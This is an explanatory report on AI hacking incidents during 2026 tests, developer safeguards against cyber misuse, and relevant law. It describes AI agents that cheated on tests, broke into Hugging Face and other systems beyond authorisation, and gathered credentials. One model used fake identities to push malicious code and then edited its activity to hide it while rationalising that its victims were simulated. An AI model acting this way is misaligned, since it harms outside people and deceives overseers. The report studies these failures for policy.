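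The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also got into accounts on four other online services and gained control of a cluster of computers in OpenAI's own research network. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flags by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scoring software also checked how they had solved the task. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in gained them no points.

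OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. One of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company refined its monitoring already knowing what had happened.

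After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some of its training. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in tests or reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. If staff receive a very severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

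### Meta's disclosure

Much less is known about Meta's case, which the company disclosed on 5 August, according to a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta had hired Irregular, the company behind the FrontierCyber challenges, to test the hacking ability of its model Muse Spark 1.1. During the test, the model hacked an outside organisation. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access. In the letter, the senator also questions how Meta decides to reduce a model's safety guardrails for a test.

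Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Irregular said that the model had not escaped from its test environment or done anything sophisticated, and that no issues remained open. Both accounts can be true, because an unsophisticated attack can alter a poorly protected system. According to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, Meta had not named the victim or the systems affected, so outsiders couldn't judge the damage.

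Irregular traced the breach to the same fault in its test environment that had caused incidents at Anthropic, and began to prepare guidance on running such tests securely. Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier that Claude models had hacked three organisations. According to Anthropic, Claude's instructions in those tests described a simulation without internet access, but Claude was connected to the open internet.

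### The AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI did 122 test runs with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Its *Incident Report* says that agents in ten of these runs took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

AISI had the developers' classifiers switched off, as it usually does in its hacking tests. It had also given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents therefore didn't escape from anything. AISI hadn't told them to stay away from outsiders, because it hadn't thought that models with modern safety training needed that instruction.

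In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of harm, but it admits that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

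AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute published its account on 4 August. It promised to watch future tests as they run, to check that each task has a legitimate solution, and to make staff justify any internet access. By October, open internet access was no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

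### Replaying the incident

During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If the model really believed this, correcting that belief should have stopped the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection.

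A long run produces more text than a model can process at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces that text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real, then let the model continue.

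The additions made no difference to the attack rate. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. The count includes runs in which the model only prepared an attack. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, with about four additions it answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test.

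Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which is common among human programmers. In about one answer in eight, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. That explanation is plausible, but they could not test it because they had no access to details of Anthropic's training.

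The researchers then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
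| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5 did. They also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at noticing when they are being tested.

OpenAI's newer models attacked more, but Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might act differently if it believed that the victims were real. GPT-5.5's zero is only limited reassurance, because when that model held back it mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome.

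### Whether the models went rogue

Some people see these incidents as the first clear cases of AI systems pursuing goals that nobody had set. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and warns that it might be the last. OpenAI uses the same phrase. The agents' notes are some of the best evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead regardless. Some stopped working on their assigned tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. Others read the same messages and refused to join in, so all of the agents had the information they needed to see that the attack was wrong.

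Others blame the people who ran the tests for telling a system to break into things, switching off its safeguards, and failing to isolate it. The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's results "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. In *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, Constellation Research also doubts that the models went rogue on their own, since it is easy to set up a test that leads to an attack. Anthropic described its July incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, according to the news site Forkast.

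Human error explains much of what happened. AISI concedes that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Irregular's mistake is probably the main cause of the Meta incident, since a model told to attack whatever it finds may have no indication that a target is real.

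But human error cannot explain why models behaved so differently in the same test. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. Those runs were not fully independent, because later agents sometimes reused accounts left by earlier ones, but the two models differed just as much in the simulated scenarios. Google's Gemini also got into three outside systems during tests. According to Google, as relayed by Willison (2026), it ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Mythos 5 continued its attack in the replay even when it had information that the company was real.

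Bruce Schneier's phrase "genie-like behavior", meaning that a wish comes true in a way the person did not expect, seems to fit the facts best. He used it in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), responding to reports that an Australian's agent, asked to reserve a place in an early gym class, had hacked the gym's system and removed another customer's booking. In most of the test incidents, too, people set the goal of capturing a flag, while the models chose the victims and methods. The word "rogue" is misleading if it suggests a machine with plans of its own. The OpenAI agents that abandoned their tasks for the group came closest to that, though the group was still trying to pass the test.

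### Rules on release and rules on testing

On either account, the harm happened before release or outside normal use, which makes the dispute less important for policy. OpenAI was never going to sell its research model, and AISI used Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that ordinary customers cannot get. A law on who may buy or download a model would therefore not have protected Hugging Face or the open-source maintainer. Request filters would not have helped either, because the testers had deliberately turned them off. Criminal penalties also do little to deter an attack that no person intended.

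These attacks are the strongest evidence so far for regulating how developers build and test models, because only such rules could have prevented them. They have already prompted bills in the US Congress. They best support fairly modest requirements, such as isolating the systems being tested, monitoring them as they run and stopping the test when an alert comes in. OpenAI did not do enough of any of these in July. The attacks are weaker evidence for banning companies from building such models, because nobody has shown that a well-isolated and closely monitored test would have failed in the same way.

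There is also a good case for compulsory reporting. Google knew about its incidents in July but disclosed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. OpenAI did invite outside investigators, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three investigators working on its premises for a total of six days. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May and June and most of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, both of which an official investigator could have chosen to examine.

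Regulating tests can make it harder for developers and governments to learn what a model can do before the public gets it. AISI allowed internet access to make its results realistic, and a cautious regulator might have forbidden that. A law that requires testing before release could also lead to more tests of this kind, some of them by companies with less experience than OpenAI. Putting a government in charge doesn't guarantee safety either, since AISI is a government body and made some of the same mistakes. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Developers could meet that standard and still test their models' full abilities, though they would have to give up some realism and, as OpenAI has found, some speed.

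## Why developers hold the capability back, and how they try to

AI companies sell models that can hack, and they know almost nothing about the buyers. That is why they added the safeguards that testers switched off in the summer of 2026. Developers have published a good deal about these safeguards and why they use them. These documents are good evidence of what the safeguards are meant to do, but weaker evidence of motive, since any company will put forward the reasons that reflect well on it.

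### The reasons developers give

Anthropic's main argument is that some hacking skills help attackers far more than defenders. It applies this argument to Claude Fable 5, the version of its strongest model that it put on general sale in June 2026. Fable 5's filters block help with ransomware, for example, because defenders have little use for it. The company concedes that every security skill has some defensive use, and that professionals regularly practise a few of the skills it blocks, such as hiding from antivirus software. It blocks those skills anyway because they can do great harm and real attackers often use them.

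Anthropic takes the opposite view of finding vulnerabilities, arguing that defenders gain more than attackers from learning about a flaw, provided the finder reports it responsibly. The security profession has long held the same view, but the argument depends on somebody fixing the flaw. By November, maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

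A second reason for holding a model back is to give defenders time. Anthropic meant Project Glasswing to let its partners patch their code before Mythos Preview, or a model like it, became widely available. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations.

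The head start lasted nine weeks, from 7 April until Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on sale to the public on 9 June. Partners may have fixed many of their own products by then, but most of the open-source repairs were still outstanding. Fable 5's filters therefore had to protect software that had not yet been patched.

Some developers see less reason to hold back. The AI company Reflection rated the hacking risk of its first model, Beam, as "Limited" and then published the weights. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) argues that Beam adds little to what attackers can do with existing tools, and that open release benefits defenders. This marginal-risk argument gets easier to make as other developers release more open-weight models.

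### Government pressure, legal exposure and reputation

Governments influence these decisions more than the developers' arguments about attack and defence suggest. OpenAI acknowledges some of this influence in a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Increases ‘Trusted Access for Cyber’*, saying that conversations with national security leaders informed its rules on access.

Anthropic's conduct is stronger evidence that outside pressure plays a part. After the US government restricted Fable 5 in June over a reported way round its safeguards, the company trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. Yet it maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the behaviour was routine defensive work and that several weaker models could do the same. If it had acted only on its own view of the risk, it would probably not have trained the classifier.

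Legal exposure is a plausible motive, but there is little evidence for it. Neither of Anthropic's two posts on Fable 5's safeguards mentions liability. Still, a company that knew its model could run intrusions and sold it without precautions would be in a weak position if a victim sued, and developers presumably know this.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly discusses reputation as a motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies then take an interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. On this account, caution attracts talent and business. That doesn't make it insincere, because Amodei's plan for improving the industry relies on competitors copying the caution,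 and they would have no reason to do so unless it benefited the company.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Warning that a product is too dangerous to sell is also a way to advertise its power. Woodward and Rogoyski suspected AI developers in general of doing this, and Epoch AI relays the same suspicion about Mythos Preview. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

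Investors don't seem to mind the warnings, though share prices move for many reasons. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on 30 November after Amodei announced a series of safety delays. The company had joined the stock market only 11 days earlier, in an offering that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

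The best reply comes from AISI, which sells no models and judged Mythos Preview to be a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving fast. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* treats those results as evidence against the claim of "marketing hype", and guesses that the truth lies somewhere in between.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 gives the sceptics less support than they think. If a second company's model scores about the same, the ability is more likely to be real. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence about harm rather than ability, and OpenAI had put filters on GPT-5.5 too. The comparison does undermine the hope that one company can keep an ability from becoming available by withholding its own model.

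Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit one's own company. He answers that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit", and in his later essay he adds that it has given up revenue to do so, though outsiders can't check how much. A warning can be both true and good for business, so independent tests are a better basis for judging it than the developer's motive. Such tests largely support the warning about Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's "critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra has much less public evidence behind it.

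### Leaving attack material out of the training data

Training is the earliest point at which a developer can act. Reflection excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and material on attackers' methods from Beam's training data. This approach appeals to open-weight developers because people who download a model can strip out its training to refuse, but would need data, skill and computing power to teach it the missing knowledge.

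Beam then attempted 50 hacking challenges supplied by Irregular. It solved 9 of the 14 easy ones and about half of the 21 medium ones. On the 14 hard ones, it had the second-highest score among the open models compared, although no model solved more than six. It failed the only expert challenge. Reflection describes Beam's ability as competent but limited, and similar to that of comparable open-weight models.

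Beam can therefore still hack, even with the material left out. The filtering may have made it worse at hacking, but Reflection compared Beam with other companies' models and not with an unfiltered Beam, so the effect is unknown.

Oddly, Beam fell furthest behind the other models on the easy challenges. Most of the others solved all or nearly all of these. Perhaps the missing material would have taught Beam the standard tricks that easy challenges rely on, while hard ones depend more on general reasoning. But Beam's training to refuse hacking requests could also explain the gap, as could its scaffold, which Reflection had not tuned for security work.

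It is also unclear how much attack material Reflection removed. Reflection describes filtering its pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns, for duplicates, personal data and sexual or similar content, but it leaves filters for individual kinds of harm for the future. It may have removed the attack material at a later stage of training or by cruder means.

A developer can also try to remove a skill after training, which researchers call *unlearning*. Developers usually train the finished model further so that it does badly on chosen material but as well as before on everything else. The material is hard to choose for hacking, because a model has to recognise a memory error either to exploit it or to fix it.

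Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and monitoring as safeguards for Fable 5, but not unlearning. Reflection's safety work consisted of filtering data and training the model to behave differently. Anthropic put a filter in front of a model that can still hack, which suggests that it couldn't remove the skill cleanly or that one filtered model was cheaper than two separate ones. The case for unlearning hacking skills remains speculative because no test on a strong model has been published.

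### Whether a strong programmer can be a weak attacker

Developers' accounts suggest that models gain hacking skill as they learn to program, even when no one trains them to hack. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that the model's abilities came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. This account is plausible, though Anthropic has some interest in it because it makes the danger look like a by-product rather than a choice. Beam also fits the account, since Reflection trained it extensively in software engineering and command-line use, which make up most of what a hacking agent does.

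However, some hacking skills are closer to programming than others. Finding a flaw is much like ordinary debugging, but smuggling stolen data out of a network or hiding malware from a security product takes specialised knowledge that most programmers never need. Data filtering should work better on this specialised knowledge, and Anthropic thinks defenders would lose least from its removal. An agent with a web browser, though, can look up much of what its training left out.

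So a developer can probably build a model that programs well but is somewhat weaker at cyberattacks, at least when it works offline. There is no good evidence yet that anyone can build one that programs well but is poor at attacks. To find out, researchers would have to train two models identically except for the attack material, then compare their programming and hacking. That would be very expensive at Beam's size. Small models would be cheaper to train, but they may be too poor at hacking for the comparison to mean much.

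### Choosing who gets the model

Because the leading developers can't separate the skills cleanly, they give different customers different levels of access. In June Anthropic released one model as two products. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, with its hacking safeguards lifted, went only to a vetted group of defenders and operators of critical infrastructure, while anyone could buy Fable 5. When Fable 5's filters flag a request involving hacking, biology, chemistry or *distillation* (training another model on Claude's answers), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

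The two products cost the same, so Anthropic charges nothing extra for the unlocked skill. Both are much cheaper than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 200 organisations, by SC Media's count, before it released abilities of that level to the public in Fable 5.

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has three levels. OpenAI recommends the ordinary GPT-5.5 for reviewing code, writing patches and thinking through possible threats. Users who have verified that they do defensive work get the same model with more precise filters, which let them analyse malware or check whether a reported flaw is real. GPT-5.5-Cyber is for people whose job is to attack systems with permission, and it helps them develop exploits and carry out penetration tests. The Decoder reports that even this version blocks requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems.

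OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive on security requests, and its users accept stricter verification and monitoring in return. IT Brief New Zealand reports that individuals using the most permissive models must turn on extra account security. Organisations can instead confirm that their staff log in with a phishing-resistant method. These conditions matter because vetted accounts are worth stealing, and attackers have used stolen AI credentials before, as in the ShinyHunters case.

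Vetting also cannot establish what people will do, only who they are. It favours organisations that are easy to check. It is easier for a bank to prove that it defends its own network than for an unpaid software maintainer or a lone researcher to prove that their work is defensive, although the maintainer's code may run on far more computers.

Open-weight developers can hardly choose their users. The Swiss project behind Apertus 1.5 comes closest by requiring people to accept an acceptable-use policy before they download the model. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the download page records their agreement and lets the project send them updates. The project also tested the model by hand for offensive hacking before release. But a criminal can still click "agree", and the licence allows people to pass on copies.

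### Checking each request

Most of the protection on public versions works while someone is using the model. Developers train the model to refuse some requests. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks the ordinary GPT-5.5 for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The system may flag the chat, or the model may decline and offer something defensive, such as a program that checks whether a site uses a vulnerable version.

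Classifiers work separately from the model, so they can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers, according to SC Media. In the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem.

Monitoring catches some of the misuse that gets past other safeguards. Anthropic uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse once a model is on sale. Before it launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, for instance, it concluded that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, so it built in a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

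Fable 5's hacking classifiers sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Write ransomware | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Write an exploit for a penetration test | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Find a flaw that other models or tools can already find | Often allow it, but block a large share as a precaution |
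| Benign | Fix a known flaw in a program | Allow it |

Professionals carry out activities in the high-risk category every day. Anthropic writes that the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones only in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier can't determine either, so Fable 5 blocks requests from both professionals and criminals.

Anthropic regards a search for vulnerabilities as low-risk if other widely available models could find the flaw, and high-risk if they couldn't, because Fable 5 would then give an attacker an ability not available elsewhere. Under this marginal-risk test, what Fable 5 may do depends partly on what competitors release. Each time a rival releases a better model, more of Fable 5's ability becomes safe to unlock by this standard, even though the world has not become any safer. The test is also difficult to apply. A request to check a program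 for flaws looks the same whether the flaws are easy or hard to find, so the classifier may have to judge by the answer.

### The safety margin

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through. Anthropic prefers the first kind of mistake, so it sets its classifiers to block requests that don't look very clearly safe, even if they are probably harmless. The company calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the *safety margin*, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

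The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model that nobody can jailbreak. But many jailbreaks unlock only a narrow range of behaviour, and if that range falls within the margin, the user gets help with something that was unlikely to do harm. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks based on the same reasoning.

As the margin widens, a filter soon blocks many more honest requests for each additional malicious one it stops. In the earlier illustration, one request in a thousand is malicious, and a filter that stops 90 percent of malicious requests and 5 percent of honest ones blocks about 56 honest requests for each malicious one. If a wider margin raises those rates to 99 percent and 15 percent, then out of every million requests the filter stops 90 more malicious ones and about 100,000 more honest ones. That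 is about 1,100 honest requests for each additional malicious one, or 20 times as many as before.

The rates are invented, but real filters have the same problem, because the malicious requests that are hardest to catch are the ones that look most innocent. Blocking some honest users may still be justified if a single successful attack could shut down a power station. Anthropic also reduces the harm to those users by passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so they usually get a weaker answer instead of none.

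### Judging the request and not the person

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, think that developers rely too much on broad bans by topic. Most of them work at Irregular. With the help of security practitioners, they arrived at five properties on which to rate a request:

- *Offensive action contribution* is how much of an attack's work the model would do.
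- *Offensive risk* is how much harm that attack could cause.
- *Technical complexity* is how much expertise the answer would supply.
- *Defensive benefit* is how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- *Expected frequency for legitimate users* is how often honest people ask for such a thing.

If someone asks a model to check private code for common flaws, the model would contribute little to an attack, because the hard parts would remain. If the user also wants an exploit for each flaw, the contribution is meaningful. If the user then wants the model to find vulnerable targets on the internet and attack them, the model does nearly everything. Anthropic's categories would probably put these requests in much the same order, but unlike the five ratings, they don't show how a developer weighed the harm against the benefit. Technical complexity, for example, counts toward both harm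 and benefit, since an expert answer gives more to an unskilled attacker and to an unskilled defender.

By design, the ratings don't depend on what users say about their intentions. Linder and colleagues wrote two requests that differed only in the introduction. Both asked for the same actions, including collecting passwords from a company's cloud storage and deleting the logs. Three leading models refused one version and complied with the other. A single pair of requests can't show how common this is. The models were right to refuse a person who announced a crime. The problem is that they complied once the wording changed, since any criminal can reword a request.

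This seems to conflict with Anthropic's view that context distinguishes a penetration tester from a thief. The two positions are compatible if someone checks the context outside the conversation. Typing a claim into a chat doesn't prove it, but a developer can verify a user's employer and contract before granting access. It then makes sense to judge the public's requests by content and reserve the more dangerous help for people who have passed the checks.

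The framework has two important limits. It doesn't set a threshold for restricting requests, which depends on how much risk a developer will accept. It also rates each request separately, so an attacker can split an operation into many small tasks that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite the September 2025 espionage campaign as an example, and conclude that developers also need controls that assess requests together.

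### What the safeguards cost honest users

The filters interfere with defensive security work. The Decoder gives the example of a researcher who has to reproduce a known flaw to patch it, which looks like an attack to a filter. Anthropic admits that the classifier it added to Fable 5 in June also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic said at launch that Opus 4.8 had to step in during fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The share must be far higher among people who work in security, since most sessions have nothing to do with it. The figure also predates the stricter classifier. Forrester warns that companies now depend on a safeguard they don't operate, and that the gap between the haves and have-nots of computer security has widened.

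Beam's results suggest how hard it is to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Across conversations on 15 kinds of harm, of which hacking is one, it turned away or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. During one stage of safety training, its refusal of harmful requests improved by 8.3 percent while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent. A later stage reversed most of both changes.

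When Reflection applied the same safety training to a model five times as large, unnecessary refusals fell by almost half, and the model became only slightly worse at refusing harmful requests. Stronger models may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which would let future filtering block fewer harmless requests.

For now, the restrictions mostly hinder honest users, and many attackers can avoid them. Britain's NCSC traced the autumn's attacks to cheap open models and illegally resold access, which a stricter filter on Fable 5 would not have affected. This is an argument for keeping the safety margin narrow on tasks that open models can already do, but it is a weaker argument against filtering abilities that only the strongest closed models have.

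### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused general release of new frontier models, and delayed some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026) also reports the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

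The pause is separate from another decision in the same essay, to delay pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks, until January. The training delay restricts development, while the pause restricts the release of existing models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the training delay does not affect models already on sale, and Amodei's wording implies the same about the pause.

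The pause follows from Anthropic's choice to filter a capable model instead of building a less capable one. If the filters provide most of the protection, a better model needs better filters, and the company can't safely sell the model until it has them. Anthropic deserves some credit for accepting the commercial cost of pausing. But Amodei announced the pause without explaining what standard the classifiers failed to meet, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the classifiers have improved enough when sales resume. Anthropic's classifiers also cover biology and chemistry, so hacking may not be the only concern.

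A pause on general release does nothing to prevent accidents like those of the summer, which happened during testing. Amodei describes another step that is more relevant to them. Anthropic delayed its own staff's full use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

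## What existing laws and proposed bills restrict

No statute required Anthropic to pause its releases in November 2026. The main laws on computer crime and AI punish people who attack computers or supply criminal tools, and they require developers to assess and report risks. None of them prohibits a company from building a general-purpose model on the grounds that it can hack. In the United States, the leading companies have waited for the government's agreement before releasing models, though no statute requires this.

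### Computer crime law

Hacking laws mostly apply to whoever breaks in, whatever tool they use. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to get into a computer without authorisation or to damage one deliberately. A person who uses an AI agent to break into a company's network can be guilty of the same offence as someone who types the commands by hand.

Many countries also punish people who supply the tools. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires member countries under Article 6 to make it a crime to produce, sell, distribute or possess a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, interception or damage to data. The accused must intend that someone use the program for such an offence. Paragraph 2 exempts people with a legitimate purpose, such as the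 authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would hardly ever be able to prove that a program had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every program a criminal might use, which would have left intent as the only test. They settled on "primarily" and expected that word to exclude most dual-use tools.

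The UN convention against cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, has nearly the same rule in Article 11 as the Budapest Convention, including its intent test and exemption. The UN convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Both treaties let countries opt out of much of the rule. The United States opted out of the Budapest version for tools that damage data or disrupt systems, but not for tools that break into them.

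### Whether a model could count as a criminal tool

A general-purpose model such as Claude almost certainly falls outside Article 6, because its developer designs it for writing, programming and many other tasks, and hacking is not its primary purpose. Even if a court disagreed, it would still have to find that the developer intended the model to be used for crimes. Knowing that a few customers will commit crimes does not amount to intent, and safeguards against misuse make intent even harder to prove.

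GPT-5.5-Cyber comes closer, because OpenAI adapted it for attack work. But OpenAI offers it to vetted penetration testers, a use that paragraph 2 exempts. The developer of ARTEX, the attack software that spread in summer 2026, also presented it as a penetration-testing program. A prosecutor would need evidence that the developer meant criminals to use it, and the thousands of control panels that appeared later are evidence only of what other people did.

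Article 6 covers someone who retrains an open-weight model on exploits to sell it to criminals, since that person has adapted the model for crime. It also covers malware that a model writes, in which case the guilty party is the person who asked for it with criminal intent.

National versions of the rule differ. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2009 that the German offence does not cover a dual-use program merely because criminals can use it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is stricter than the treaty. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program, or offer to, believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, so the British seller of Claude-written ransomware could be guilty even without making a sale.

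Read literally, section 3A might also apply to a developer who publishes an open-weight model and expects some criminals to download it. A prosecution seems unlikely because, under their guidance, British prosecutors should consider whether a program has wide legitimate use. The maximum sentence is two years.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI but does not ban building a model that can hack. Since August 2025, it has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, including those that can hack (The Framework Newsletter, 2026). The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, roughly those whose abilities match the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold.

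The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights. The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities, including help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, as a risk to consider.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply. It lists "cyber offence" among four risks that every signatory must assess, and defines it as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them much easier for unskilled people. Signatories decide beforehand how much risk they will accept, measure each model against that limit, and promise to continue developing, selling or using the model only if it stays within the limit.

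That promise is the closest thing now in force to a limit on building a model that can hack. The limit is weak because each company proposes its own threshold. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did, and show in another way that they comply with the Act.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would probably have been exempt, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

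### American states

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that American states have kept passing AI laws although the Trump administration regards much AI regulation as an obstacle. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model when they deploy it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

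SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to the risk of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so the definition covers models that attack on their own rather than criminals who use them. The espionage campaign of September 2025 would not have qualified, because people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

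SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in either. Most incidents that a company must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The only other kind involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and the company must report it only if it reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk.

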